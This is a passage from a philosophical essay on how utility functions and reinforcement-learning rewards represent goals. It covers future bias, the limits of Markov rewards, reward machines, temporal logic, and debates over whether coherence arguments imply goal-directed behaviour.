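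Constant discounting cannot represent future bias. If we extend a daily factor of 0.9 into the past, a pain yesterday gets a weight of 1/0.9, or about 1.11, and a pain twenty days ago gets about 8.2. This is the opposite of what Parfit's patient feels. We could instead make the weights shrink in both directions from the present, but their peak would then move as time passed. Callender concludes that no model can discount the past in a way that is consistent over time.

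### The pain pump

Dougherty argues that people can act indirectly on future bias if they are also averse to risk, meaning they will accept slightly more pain on average to narrow the gap between a good outcome and a bad one. If this is right, any inconsistency in future bias can't be dismissed as harmless on the grounds that nobody can act on a preference about the past.

He changes the operations so that the patient is equally likely to have either of two courses of surgery. The early course involves four hours of pain on Tuesday and one hour on Thursday, and the late course involves three hours on Thursday. On Monday, all the pain is in the future, so the early course is worse by two hours. A doctor offers her a pill that reduces Thursday's pain by 29 minutes on the early course and increases it by 31 minutes on the late course. The pill narrows the gap to one hour and adds only one minute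 to her expected pain, so she takes it.

By Wednesday, any pain on Tuesday is over and she no longer minds it much, so the late course is now the bad outcome. The doctor offers a second pill, which increases Thursday's pain by 30 minutes on the early course and reduces it by 30 minutes on the late one. This narrows the gap between the two courses in pain still to come without adding to the average, so she takes this pill too.

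| Course | Monday's pill | Wednesday's pill | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | −29 minutes | +30 minutes | +1 minute |
| Late | +31 minutes | −30 minutes | +1 minute |

She ends up with an extra minute of pain and gains nothing, whichever course she is on. Knowing about both offers in advance does not help, because each day she prefers to take that day's pill whatever she does about the other.

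The argument does not show which of the patient's attitudes is at fault. Dougherty considers giving up the claim that rational people cannot be pain pumps, since she could avoid the loss if she could bind herself on Monday. One might also blame her risk aversion, or only its combination with future bias. Dougherty rejects future bias, though "somewhat hesitantly". His reason is that the patient endorses both of her conflicting preferences, unlike someone who becomes more conservative with age and no longer endorses his youthful politics. *Can we turn people into pain pumps?* (2023) agrees that the combination is irrational, but denies that this gives us reason to blame future bias.

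Dougherty's later paper *Future-Bias and Practical Reason* (2015) argues, without relying on the pills, that we should trade past pleasures and pains against other goods at the same rate as future ones. Parfit's own view of time also counted against the bias. Parfit (1995) said in an interview that an objective present could seem to justify the bias, but that he was inclined to think "now" no more objective than "I" or "here".

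### Striving and time preference

Even if future bias is irrational, people have it, so a theory that describes them needs centred histories or something equivalent. But this conclusion concerns time preference, not striving. Parfit's patient is not striving for anything as he waits in bed for the nurse, and someone can strive without future bias or any other tensed preference. The professor hurrying down the hall needs only a fixed wish to be on time and an accurate belief about the time.

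The opening argument is therefore right that a tenseless ranking does not represent an end as still ahead. On the explanatory reading, a description of striving must include the agent's changing sense of where she is in her pursuit. But the walker's thought "I am not there yet" is a belief, and we can add it to the model without changing her ranking.

Tensed preferences can still affect whether someone strives at all. Suppose the man who wants to play his piano but never starts discounts hyperbolically, and that an evening's practice takes effort he values at −6 and brings a benefit he values at 10 the next day. Practising this evening is worth −6 + 10/2 = −1, so he puts it off. From this evening's standpoint, practising tomorrow is worth −6/2 + 10/3, or about 0.33, so he sincerely intends to start then. When tomorrow comes, he makes the same calculation and waits another day. Strotz called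 this the "mañana effect". The man knows what day it is, so his beliefs are not at fault. With a constant daily discount factor of 0.9, practising this evening would be worth −6 + 9 = 3, and he would do it.

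## What a reward for states cannot express

Some goals concern how events at different times relate to each other. Suppose a commuter walks to work each morning and home each evening, either along the river or over the hill. She doesn't mind which route she takes, but she likes to come home the way she went. Whether walking home by the river is good or bad therefore depends on which route she took that morning.

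The commuter's preference is a test case for the reward hypothesis, which the computer scientist Richard Sutton put forward in 2004. He proposed that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected total of a single number that the agent receives over time. The hypothesis does not specify what this number may depend on. In practice, reinforcement learning nearly always uses Markov rewards, which do not depend on anything before the current step, so they cannot express her preference.

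### Coming home the same way

The morning is state X and the evening is state Y, and they alternate whatever the commuter does. In each state she can take action 1 (the river) or action 2 (the hill), so she has four policies, written with the morning's action first: 11, 12, 21 and 22. Only 11 and 22 are acceptable.

Suppose that some Markov reward r makes these two policies better than the other two. Under policy 12, for example, the first day is worth r(X,1) + γr(Y,2), and every later day repeats the same rewards with more discounting. We can therefore rank the policies by their first days. If we compare policies that start with the same morning walk, we find that:

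- 11 is better than 12 only if r(Y,1) is greater than r(Y,2).
- 22 is better than 21 only if r(Y,2) is greater than r(Y,1).

These cannot both be true, so no such reward exists. A different discount factor would not help, because it multiplies both evening rewards equally. Rewarding transitions would not help either, because the next state is the same whichever way she walks.

If the state also includes her last action, "evening after the river" and "evening after the hill" are different states. She can then receive 1 for taking the river in the first state, 1 for taking the hill in the second, and 0 otherwise. With γ = 0.9, policies 11 and 22 each earn 0.9 + 0.9³ + 0.9⁵ + …, or about 4.74, while 12 and 21 earn nothing. This reward is again Markov, and it expresses her goal.

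### Which tasks a Markov reward can express

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, studied this kind of failure in general. They imagine that Alice has a task in mind for Bob, a learner who maximises whatever reward she gives him. She can specify the task in three ways:

- *A set of acceptable policies*: the acceptable policies must all be equally good, and better than all the others.
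- *An ordering of policies*: Alice says which policies are better than which, and may leave some pairs uncompared.
- *An ordering of trajectories*: she does the same for sequences of states and actions of a fixed length. She might ask Bob to reach a goal safely within thirty steps or, failing that, a halfway point within twenty.

They prove that, for each of these kinds of task, there are environments with tasks that no Markov reward function can express. Their example reverses the commuter's goal, since Bob must take each action in exactly one of two states. The proof for trajectories is just as short. The values of the commuter's two good days add up to r(X,1) + r(X,2) + γr(Y,1) + γr(Y,2). Her two bad days add up to the same amount, so the good days cannot both be better than the bad ones.

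The theorem does not imply that every environment contains such a task. In an environment with only one state, Alice can express any set of acceptable policies by giving a reward of 1 for the acceptable actions and 0 for the rest. This is a counterexample to an informal restatement by Abel and Ho, which makes the broader claim about sets of acceptable policies.

The proofs also suggest which tasks a reward cannot express. One can turn any suboptimal policy into an optimal one by changing the action in one state at a time, without ever lowering the policy's value. A reward can therefore single out a set of policies only if such a series of changes stays inside the set. To get from 11 to 22, the commuter would have to pass through 12 or 21, which are unacceptable. Similarly, a reward cannot express the task "always move in the same direction" on a grid, because going left everywhere and going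 up everywhere differ in every cell.

Whether a reward can express a task also depends on how strictly we read "acceptable". Suppose the commuter only wants to avoid taking the hill both ways (policy 22), which tires her. No Markov reward makes the other three policies equal in value without making 22 equal to them. But if each river walk earns 1 and each hill walk earns 0, her first day is worth 1.9, 1 or 0.9 under the three acceptable policies and 0 under policy 22. If acceptable policies may differ in value, this reward is good enough.

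Alice can compute a suitable reward, or establish that none exists, without trial and error. A policy's value is a weighted sum of the rewards, where each weight measures how often, after discounting, the policy takes a particular action in a particular state. Requiring one policy to be better than another therefore amounts to a linear inequality in the rewards. Abel and colleagues give algorithms that solve these inequalities efficiently.

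They also tried one of these algorithms on random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets were inexpressible, and the expressible share fell as the acceptable policies became more different from one another. So the failures are not confined to contrived examples. But people don't choose their goals at random, so we can't infer from these results how often their actual goals would be inexpressible.

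A reward for states cannot express a preference about what an agent would do in situations that never arise. Suppose two walkers would take the same steps to cell 5, but if pushed back, one would set off again and the other would give up. Alice prefers the first. If nobody ever pushes them, they pass through the same cells and earn the same rewards, so no reward can rank one above the other. Ranking whole histories does not help, because their histories are identical. A walker who meets no obstacles may still be striving because of what she would do if she met one, and a ranking of what actually happens leaves this out. But if there is even a small chance of a push, the two policies lead to different lotteries over histories, and a reward can distinguish them.

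### The fifth axiom

Instead of starting with policies, one can start with preferences over histories, as Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, do. They treat a goal as a set of preferences over lotteries whose outcomes are finite sequences of observations and actions. If these preferences satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, there is a utility function u for histories. One can then define the reward for taking step t after history h as the increase in utility that it brings:

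u(h followed by t) − u(h).

When we add up these rewards, the intermediate utilities cancel, as the distances did in the undiscounted reward for progress. For the commuter, u could count the evenings on which she came home by the same route she took out, and she would receive a reward of 1 each time the count rose. In this sense, the four axioms alone are enough to make the reward hypothesis true. But the reward may depend on everything that has happened so far, and an agent with limited memory may not be able to calculate it.

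A Markov reward requires a fifth axiom, which Bowling and colleagues call *temporal γ-indifference*. Write t·A for the history that consists of step t followed by history A. In terms of utilities, the axiom is that, for every step t and all histories A and B,

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t)[u(A) − u(B)].

Here γ(t) is a number between 0 and 1 that may differ from step to step. Putting the same step in front of two histories can shrink the difference between them, by a factor that depends only on the step, but it cannot reverse their order. In the simplest case, γ(t) is always 1. Then, if a coin toss decides between A and B, the agent doesn't care whether an extra step comes before A or before B, even if it likes A much more and the step would delay A.

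The rewards follow in two lines. Let B be the empty history, in which nothing has happened yet, and set its utility to 0. The equation becomes u(t·A) − u(t) = γ(t)u(A). If we call u(t) the reward r(t), we get

u(t·A) = r(t) + γ(t)u(A).

Applying this to each step in turn gives a discounted sum of rewards. A Markov reward with a discount that may vary from step to step represents the agent's preferences if and only if they satisfy all five axioms.

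These rewards are unique up to scale, so unlike an ordinary utility function, they have a meaningful zero. A step has a positive reward if a history with just that step is better than an empty one. This zero doesn't supply the threshold for "good enough" that Phillips-Brown's account of wanting requires, because a step can be better than nothing without being good enough, and the kidnapper's victim has no option in which nothing happens.

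The commuter's preference violates the axiom. Let A be an evening by the river and B an evening on the hill. The commuter prefers A after a morning by the river and B after a morning on the hill, but under the axiom, the morning's walk cannot reverse their ranking.

Preferences about timing can also violate the axiom. Suppose a cook wants to boil an egg for exactly two minutes, and at each step she either waits a minute or takes the egg out. After one minute, she prefers waiting another minute and then taking it out to taking it out now, but after two minutes she prefers the reverse. If every minute of waiting is the same kind of step, the axiom rules out this reversal.

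A Markov reward can express some preferences about order if the discount varies between states. Someone may like cake more than soup and still want to have the soup first. With the same discount for every step, a Markov reward would put the cake first. But suppose that soup earns 1 and cake earns 2, and that cake halves the value of whatever comes after it while soup leaves it unchanged. Soup and then cake is worth 1 + 2 = 3, while cake and then soup is worth 2 + 0.5 = 2.5, so having the soup first is better.

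Wanting a two-minute egg is not irrational, so the fifth axiom is not a requirement of rationality in the way transitivity is supposed to be. Whether this preference violates the axiom depends on how we describe the steps. If the cook can see a timer, "waiting when the timer shows one minute" and "waiting when it shows two" are different steps, and the contradiction disappears.

### Putting the past into the state

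The timer and the commuter's last action are both examples of a general fix, enlarging the state until it contains whatever the goal depends on. This works, but it changes what we are ranking. A state covers only one moment, and the commuter's route this morning is not a fact about this evening unless it left a trace, such as footprints or her memory.

If the reward depends on her memory, it expresses a different goal, because she could earn it by misremembering her morning walk and coming home another way. If it depends on the route she actually took, it rewards a pair of moments, which is a short history. The repaired ranking is then no longer strictly state-based, although it is still tenseless and she can still settle it in advance.

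A *reward machine* records only as much of the past as a task requires. It has a finite number of internal states and moves between them when certain events occur (Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé, 2026, *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics*). The reward can depend on both the machine's state and the environment's, and it is Markov with respect to the two together. In one of the paper's test tasks, an agent on a grid must pick up a key and then open a door.

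Suppose the walker wants to visit cell 1 and then finish in cell 5. Her machine needs one state for "not yet visited cell 1" and another for "visited", and she receives a reward of 1 for reaching cell 5 only if the machine is in the second state. She should go left when she starts in cell 2 but right when she passes through it again, because she is then at a later stage of her pursuit.

Unlike a ranking of cells, the reward machine keeps track of how much the walker has done and what she still has to do. Its state changes as she walks, while her ranking of histories stays the same. But a reward machine has a finite number of states, so it cannot keep an unlimited count. For example, it could not express a wish to visit cell 1 exactly as often as cell 5 when the walk can be any length.

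*States as goal-directed concepts* (Amir, Niv and Langdon, 2023) reverses the usual order by deriving the states from the goal. On this account, two histories (or lotteries over histories) belong to the same state if the agent finds them equally desirable. Someone who is cold, for example, may group things by how much heat they give. Deriving states this way ensures that a goal never lacks the states needed to express it.

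Amir and colleagues suggest that this approach could cover goals such as "flow", the absorption people describe when playing sports or making art. They model such a goal by counting how often certain actions follow certain observations, and vice versa. This seems partly right, because flow is not an outcome that arrives at the end. But a Markov reward can also express a count of adjacent events once the state includes the previous event. Such a count probably doesn't capture absorption anyway, since a bored player might make the same moves. And if a state could contain the whole history, the restriction to states would rule nothing out.

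### Goals written as formulas

Temporal logic can express such goals directly. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) builds goals from conditions that must hold now, at the next step, or eventually. The walker's task is "eventually cell 1, and then eventually cell 5". The commuter's goal for one day is "the river now and the river next, or the hill now and the hill next".

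Goals can combine several conditions and offer alternatives. In one example, a maintenance robot must either repair a machine through a fixed series of actions or find an engineer and report the fault. The best policy is the one most likely to make the whole formula true, so if the repair is difficult, the robot should look for the engineer.

A temporal-logic formula is either true or false of a history. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out that, when the policies and the environment are deterministic, such a formula can only divide policies into two groups. Suppose that three routes take the walker to cell 5 in three, five and nine steps. "Eventually cell 5" is true of all three. A formula with a deadline of three steps separates the fastest route from the other two but ranks those two equally. A discounted Markov reward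 for arriving puts all three in order, because the reward is worth less the later it comes. Temporal logic and Markov rewards can each express some goals that the other cannot.

"Eventually" also puts no pressure on the agent to start. A man who wants to play the piano eventually fails only if he never plays. He can put it off this evening without making the formula any less likely to be true, as long as he is certain to play later.

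Gómez Ruiz and colleagues use a version of temporal logic in which formulas can be true or false by a margin. Suppose a car must always stay at least 10 metres behind the next one. At 12 metres the margin is 2, and at 7 metres it is −3. The margin for the whole journey is the lowest it reaches at any moment. This measure allows finer comparisons than true and false, and unlike a total, it does not let a long stretch of safe driving make up for one near miss.

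### When one number is not enough

All of these goals allow the agent to trade one thing for another at some rate. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, consider agents that refuse to. For these agents, some outcome is so bad that any chance of it makes a gamble worse than every gamble that avoids it. Suppose the walker feels this way about a tunnel collapsing on her, and prefers cell 5 to cell 4. The continuity axiom requires some gamble between cell 5 and the collapse to be exactly as good as cell 4. But any chance of a collapse makes the gamble worse than cell 4, and with no chance of one it is better, so no odds make her indifferent.

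We need two numbers to represent her preferences, and we compare them *lexicographically*, meaning that the second matters only if the first is tied. The first is the probability of avoiding the collapse, and the second measures how good the safe outcomes are. Shakerinava and colleagues show how to calculate both numbers step by step, provided that past events do not affect how the agent ranks possible futures. Lexicographic rewards therefore do not help the commuter, whose ranking depends on past events.

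The three researchers note that this kind of goal suits only objectives that the agent cannot trade off, which may be less common in practice. Nearly everything people do also carries some tiny risk, so nearly every choice would depend on the first number alone.

Several numbers can also help with the commuter's original problem. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) shows that, for any set of deterministic policies, some multidimensional Markov reward characterises it. For the commuter, ignoring discounting, we can use two rewards. The first gives her 1 for taking the hill in the morning and −1 for taking it in the evening, and the second does the reverse. If she comes home the way she went, both totals for the day are 0; otherwise one of them is −1. We can count a policy as acceptable if neither total is negative. This works only if she does not randomise,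 because tossing a coin each morning between policies 12 and 21 would also give both rewards an expected total of 0.

Hamidi and Deacon argue that biological drives cannot be reduced to a single number. Their argument does not depend on animals having many drives. They acknowledge that a drive function like Keramati and Gutkin's combines several needs into one quantity. Nor does their argument depend on value changing with context. Water is worth more to a thirsty animal, but a single reward can account for this if thirst is part of the state.

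Their argument is about limits on risk. Suppose an animal wants as much food as possible while keeping its risk of death at or below 5% a day. Its burrow offers no food and no risk, and a day in the meadow offers 10 units of food and a 10% risk. The meadow exceeds the limit, so the burrow is better. But if the animal tosses a coin between them, it expects 5 units of food at a 5% risk, which is better than staying in the burrow. Mixing each option half and half with the burrow therefore reverses their order, so the preference violates independence.

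No rewards for the burrow and the meadow can represent this preference for the coin toss over both, because the toss would be worth the average of the two, and an average cannot be higher than both. Adding the result of the toss to the state and rewarding the meadow only after heads would produce the right behaviour. But that reward would represent a preference for going out after heads, which the animal does not have.

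It is less clear that real animals have such goals. Lethal limits on temperature or blood sugar do not establish that an animal budgets its risk of death. It might treat death as a very bad outcome and accept some risk for enough food, which is consistent with a single reward. Hamidi and Deacon also argue that completeness fails because evolution produces organisms, such as grass and grasshoppers, that nobody can rank on one scale. But completeness is about the preferences of one agent, so the lack of a common scale for organisms does not show that any one organism's preferences are incomplete.

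There is also evidence that individual dopamine neurons signal errors about different features rather than one overall error. This matters for the explanatory reading because it suggests the brain may not contain a single reward signal. It does not count against the as-if reading, since a single number could still summarise the animal's choices.

### The form of a goal and its meaning

To decide whether these are limits of utility itself, we can use the distinction between form and meaning, which Abel and Ho borrow from linguistics. "Rex chased the cat" and "The cat was chased by Rex" have different forms but the same meaning. Abel and Ho regard a reward function as the form of a goal, and the preferences it represents as its meaning. Two different reward functions can therefore express the same goal, for example when one is the other plus the potential-based hints of Ng et al.

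The limit in the commuter's case comes from the form of the reward, which is assigned to states. Her preference still has an ordinary utility function, which assigns 1 to a day on which she comes home the way she went and 0 to any other day. The same is true of the two-minute egg and of visiting cell 1 before cell 5. Formulas of temporal logic also fit into expected utility theory, because the probability that a formula is true equals the expected value of a utility that is 1 when it is true and 0 when it is false. Someone can therefore accept all the results about Markov rewards and still hold that a utility function represents these goals.

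The animal's limit on risk and the walker's absolute fear of the tunnel are more serious problems, because they violate the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. Neither can be represented as maximising expected utility, whatever the utility function depends on. Both agents can still rank their options, so these are objections to expected utility and not to rankings.

Alice prefers the walker who would set off again after a push. A ranking of policies can express this preference even if the two walkers' histories are the same, because their policies differ. A ranking of histories cannot. Abel and Ho take goals to mean preferences over policies, so their account can include Alice's. But it then ranks more than outcomes, because it also considers what an agent would have done, which is not part of what happens.

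The form of a goal also matters. Abel and Ho point out that eating out less and cooking at home more are similar goals, but the second is easier to plan from, because one can start by thinking of a dish. They also describe a rat with two routes to a large piece of cheese, one on either side, each passing a small piece. If the rat wants both small pieces and averages the two routes, it walks down the middle and gets neither. To get both, it has to combine the goals first and then work out a new route.

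Two notations for the same preferences are interchangeable on the as-if reading, but they may not be on the explanatory reading, because one may describe how the agent keeps track of what it is doing. A utility function for histories and a reward machine can both favour going to cell 1 and then to cell 5. But only the machine has a separate state for having visited cell 1, and the walker must somehow remember that visit in order to turn round.

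## If whole histories are ranked, does every behaviour count as pursuit?

A ranking of whole histories can express preferences that a reward for states cannot, so even the commuter's preference has a utility function. But if a utility can depend on everything that happens, we can write one that favours any behaviour, including behaviour nobody would call a pursuit.

### A robot that only twitches

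The AI researcher Rohin Shah explained the problem in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018), replying to an argument about very intelligent machines. According to *coherence arguments*, an agent that does not maximise expected utility must be following a *dominated* strategy, meaning that another strategy never does worse and is certain to do better in at least one situation. A very intelligent machine would presumably avoid dominated strategies and therefore maximise expected utility, and many people inferred that it would pursue a goal.

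Shah denies the last step. Take any policy, and let h be the history so far and a an action. Define

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

An agent gets 1 at each step where it follows the policy and 0 at each step where it doesn't. The policy therefore maximises U, whatever the policy is.

Suppose a robot does nothing but twitch, although it could also roll left or right. Let each twitch earn a reward of 1 and each roll earn 0. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9 and an endless run, twitching at every step earns 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, while rolling once at the start and then always twitching earns only 9. The same construction works for an agent that always chooses the action whose name starts with "A", and for one that looks up each action in a randomly generated table.

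The construction needs a small repair if the run can end. Suppose the robot's battery lasts three steps, or ten if the robot spends the first step recharging. Without discounting, twitching until the battery runs out scores 3, but recharging and then twitching nine times scores 9, so the robot that only twitches no longer maximises U. We can fix this by having U add 1 for a step only if every action so far has matched the policy. Twitching then scores 3 and recharging first scores 0.

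Shah proves that we learn nothing about an agent's policy from knowing that it maximises some utility function on histories, so we can't infer that the agent is pursuing anything. This is true even if we also know that the agent is intelligent. Shah imagines an agent that predicts the future accurately and knows how to bring about different results, but whose knowledge has no effect on what it does.

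The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem still has content despite this argument. Someone with preferences over outcomes, and beliefs about how likely they are, can use it to choose between gambles, and people can break its axioms, as Allais's lotteries show. But two of the four axioms, continuity and independence, are about gambles, and if the world is deterministic and we only watch which history an agent chooses, we observe no gambles. The only remaining requirement is a transitive ranking, which we can always supply by putting the chosen history on top.

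The argument also does not show that every preference has a utility function. Shah's construction gives a function that rewards obeying the coin for the animal that tossed one to limit its risk. This function fits the animal's behaviour but misdescribes what it wants.

*There are no coherence theorems* (2023) disputes an earlier step, the claim that an agent must maximise expected utility to avoid dominated strategies. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, for example, doesn't involve dominated strategies. It assumes the four axioms, and we need something like a money pump argument to justify accepting them.

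### Too strict or too loose

The money pump argument depends on what we rank. Katja Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, imagines a traveller who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. If we rank only the cities, this looks like a money pump, because she has paid twice to end up where she started. But she wanted to spend some time in Paris and then come home, and a ranking of histories can put that trip at the top.

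A ranking of cities is therefore too strict, because it makes an ordinary holiday look irrational, but an unrestricted ranking of histories is too loose. In a ranking that favours reaching the summit, the history in which a climber finds one route blocked and tries another comes first. But we could equally well rank first the history in which a rock rolls down the same mountain and stops against a tree, and the rock would then "maximise" its utility as perfectly as any climber does.

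A suitable ranking exists for the rock as well as the climber, so the existence of one is no evidence of an end. The ranking that favours the summit may still describe the climber's end correctly.

Ranking states instead of histories would not completely solve this, since a ranking that is indifferent between all states also fits every behaviour. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, recall an old result from *inverse reinforcement learning*, which tries to infer an agent's rewards from its behaviour. A reward of 0 for everything is consistent with any behaviour, because every policy earns the same reward. To learn something from a ranking of states, we must also require that it strictly favour what the agent does over the alternatives. The commuter's policies are a clear case of pursuit, but they fail that test, as the expressivity theorems would lead us to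 expect.

### Goals that shorten the description

One solution, which Ronny Fernandez proposed in a comment on Shah's essay, is to count a ranking only if it is simpler than the behaviour it explains. He grants that the twitching robot maximises some utility function U, but points out that we lose nothing by ignoring it. A program that predicts the robot need only print "twitch" again and again. A program that predicted the robot from U would have to represent the world, work out the consequences of each possible movement, and select the twitch. It would be much longer and no more accurate. We must also know what the robot does before we can write U down, so U cannot help us predict it.

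By contrast, someone could calculate a chess program's next move by hand from its code, but she would usually do better to ask what she would play if she wanted to win.

Citing a goal shortens the description of behaviour most when circumstances vary. Suppose a town has 20 junctions and 10 roads that may be open or closed each day. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 patterns of closures, so a complete table of a pedestrian's turns has 20 × 1,024 = 20,480 entries. If she always takes the shortest open route to the station, we can replace the table with a map and one sentence. Citing a goal barely shortens the description of a thermostat, because "turn on the heat below 20 degrees" is already as short as "keep the room at 20 degrees".

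Shah accepts a similar claim. He expects an agent that explicitly represents its utility function and maximises it to be goal-directed most of the time, because a function must be fairly simple for anyone to write it down.

Even so, simplicity is an awkward test for pursuit. If the simplest description is the one that saves an observer the most effort, the answer depends on the observer. A man who knows nothing about computers may find it easiest to predict his laptop by supposing that it is trying to obstruct him. Fernandez's other version of the test, the length of the shortest program, depends less on the observer. Switching programming languages changes the lengths by at most a fixed amount, however complicated the behaviour is. But for something as simple as a thermostat, that amount could exceed the length of the whole description.

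A simple goal can also fit an agent's behaviour by accident. *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* describes a robot programmed to shoot a laser at anything that appears blue. "It wants there to be less blue in the world" is a short and fairly accurate description. But the robot would also shoot at a hologram of a blue object, and if we put colour-inverting lenses on its camera, it would leave blue things alone. The essay calls it a "behavior-executor, not a utility-maximizer", and suggests that any goal belonged to the department that had it built. We can rule out the simple goal only by trying the hologram or the lenses, so a short description is good evidence of pursuit only if it still fits after changes like these.

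### Starting from goals

Another reply to Shah is that coherence arguments were meant to describe things that have goals, not to identify which things have them. If an agent cares about reaching certain outcomes and is good at it, expected utility is the right model of how it chooses. Shah finds this order of reasoning in Stephen Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives*, which first defines an artificial intelligence as a system with goals and then argues that such a system would turn its goals into a utility function.

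This is a good defence of expected utility theory, but it means accepting that the theory can't distinguish the climber from the rock, because it applies only once we have decided that the climber, unlike the rock, has an end.

Grace accepts that any behaviour is *possible* for a coherent agent but thinks Shah's conclusion does not follow, because coherence may still make some behaviours more *likely*. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* also grants that any behaviour is possible. Grace replies that whether an agent is coherent depends on its actual preferences and beliefs, not on preferences an observer could invent for it.

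She imagines an assistant program that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It then switches to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and later accepts $1 off for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 and has lost the morning classes that justified the higher price. Suppose the assistant internally has separate preferences for gym access, better memberships and saving money, and weighs them differently each time. Then it is wasting a dollar a week by its own standards, which gives it a reason to change, even though one could say that it wanted exactly this series of deals.

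The idea of preferences that behaviour doesn't reveal may seem odd, so Grace illustrates it with two parked cars. In the first, a couple are enjoying sitting together. In the second, one partner wants to climb a mountain, the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will let the car go the other's way. Both cars are standing still, but we would expect the second to drive off once its couple settle their disagreement.

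Grace thinks agents can become more coherent by reforming themselves, by having makers who correct them, or by competing with agents who waste less. She suggests that a creature that values red balls inconsistently, at anything between ten and fifteen blue balls, will probably settle on about twelve. It is much less likely to start caring about the exact sequence of its trades. It will probably also pursue balls more effectively, because it no longer works against itself. She calls these ideas hypotheses, and notes that people still give incoherent answers to Allais's problem after hundreds of thousands of years, so the pressure towards coherence can't be overwhelming.

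The suggestion about where reform leads is plausible for creatures that already want things like balls or money, but it depends on the explanatory reading of utility. On the as-if reading, there are no hidden preferences for the behaviour to conflict with, so the pressure has nothing to act on. Grace says the coherence arguments may not apply to a creature that has no preferences beyond a tendency to behave in certain ways. Her argument gives us reason to expect more pursuit from things that already have preferences, but it doesn't show which things those are.

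### Training on outcomes

The way an agent was made could also give us reason to assume that it cares about outcomes. Reinforcement learning that rewards later results will weaken any habit that delays them. Suppose the walker in the row of five cells likes going back and forth between cells 2 and 3. Her trainer gives a reward of 1 for arriving in cell 5, with γ = 0.9. The direct route has a discounted return of 0.81, one extra round trip reduces this to about 0.66, and two reduce it to about 0.53. If training works, the round trips should become rarer, even though a ranking of histories could have put them first. Natural selection has a similar effect on animals that waste energy running in circles.

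This seems right, and it explains why we rarely meet anything like the twitching robot. But it rules out only odd preferences that put the agent at a disadvantage. If the river route and the hill route take equally long, a trainer who rewards the commuter for reaching home will never discourage her from wanting to return the way she went. A trainer can also reward how something is done as easily as the result. For example, a dance teacher corrects each step, and her pupils learn to care about the sequence.

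Training on outcomes also does not guarantee that the learner has a goal of its own. It favours whatever behaviour earned the reward, and in a small enough set of situations a fixed habit may earn as much as a plan. Training also produced the rat that keeps running to the old place after the experimenters have moved the water.

### Measuring the gain

If the reason to attribute a goal is that it helps predict behaviour, we can try to measure how much it helps. The general idea comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's *intentional stance*, on which we treat something as having beliefs and desires when doing so is useful. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), Matt MacDermott and colleagues turned a version of this idea into a numerical measure called *maximum entropy goal-directedness*.

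The calculation starts with a utility function that might describe the agent's goal. For each level of expected utility that the agent could reach, we find the policy that reaches it and is otherwise as random as possible. "Maximum entropy" refers to this randomness, and its purpose is to avoid building into the prediction anything except the goal and how well the agent achieves it. These policies range from tossing a coin to always choosing the best action. We then take the one that predicts the agent's actual behaviour best, and ask how much better it does than a guess that treats all the options as equally likely. With logarithms to base 2, the gain for a decision between n options is

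average of log₂ p(a) − log₂(1/n),

where p(a) is the probability that the prediction gave to the action the agent took. Over several decisions, we add up the gains. If we don't know the agent's goal, we can try a whole class of utility functions and keep the highest score.

For example, suppose we put a walker in cell 2 or cell 4, with equal chances, and she takes one step to the left or right. The candidate goal is to be in cell 3. A prediction based on this goal gives some probability q to the step into cell 3, and gives the same q in both starting cells. If she always steps into cell 3, the best q is 1. The average logarithm is then 0, and since log₂(1/2) is −1, the gain is 1 bit, the highest possible score for a choice between two options. If she steps into cell 3 nine times out of ten, the best q is 0.9 and the gain is

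0.9 log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1 + 1 ≈ 0.53.

If we replace her with a robot that always rolls right, its behaviour is perfectly predictable, but this goal does not help us predict it. The robot rolls into cell 3 from cell 2 and away from cell 3 from cell 4, so the best q is 1/2 and the gain is 0. The table adds two other candidate goals.

| Behaviour | Be in cell 3 | Be as far right as possible | Take one's own usual step |
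|---|---|---|---|
| Always steps into cell 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Steps into cell 3 nine times in ten | 0.53 | 0 | 0.53 |
| Always rolls right | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Tosses a coin | 0 | 0 | 0 |

One advantage of this measure is that an agent scores 0 for a goal it cannot fail to reach. If cells 1, 3 and 5 were equally good, every step from cell 2 or cell 4 would be a success, and the prediction would be no better than a guess. The person watching a race on television also scores 0 for the goal that her favourite wins, since nothing she does affects the result. Another advantage is that the score comes in degrees, unlike a bare statement that the agent maximises something.

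The last column of the table is Shah's construction again. If we allow utility functions that reward the agent for doing whatever it usually does, every predictable thing gets the maximum score. The measure is informative only if we restrict the candidates, for example to functions of where the walker ends up. But that restriction excludes goals like the commuter's, which concern the actions themselves. We could include hers by allowing functions of two walks at a time, or of any pattern that a small reward machine can record. Both are sensible compromises between states and unrestricted histories, but the formula for the score gives no basis for choosing between them.

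### Choosing a frame

Abel and colleagues argue that such choices are unavoidable. They start from a definition that says an agent must have a boundary that separates it from its surroundings, be the source of its own actions, have a goal, and adapt what it does in light of that goal. They claim that nobody can decide whether a system meets any of these conditions without first making a choice, and they call the set of these choices a *reference frame*.

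The physicist Niels Bohr's example of someone exploring a room with a stick illustrates the problem with boundaries, because we may count the stick as part of the person or as part of the room. On the source of action, Abel and colleagues compare a bird flapping its wings with a wall that a wrecking ball knocks over. It seems obvious that only the bird acts, but when researchers have tried to identify agents from a diagram of causes and effects, the answer has depended on which variables they included.

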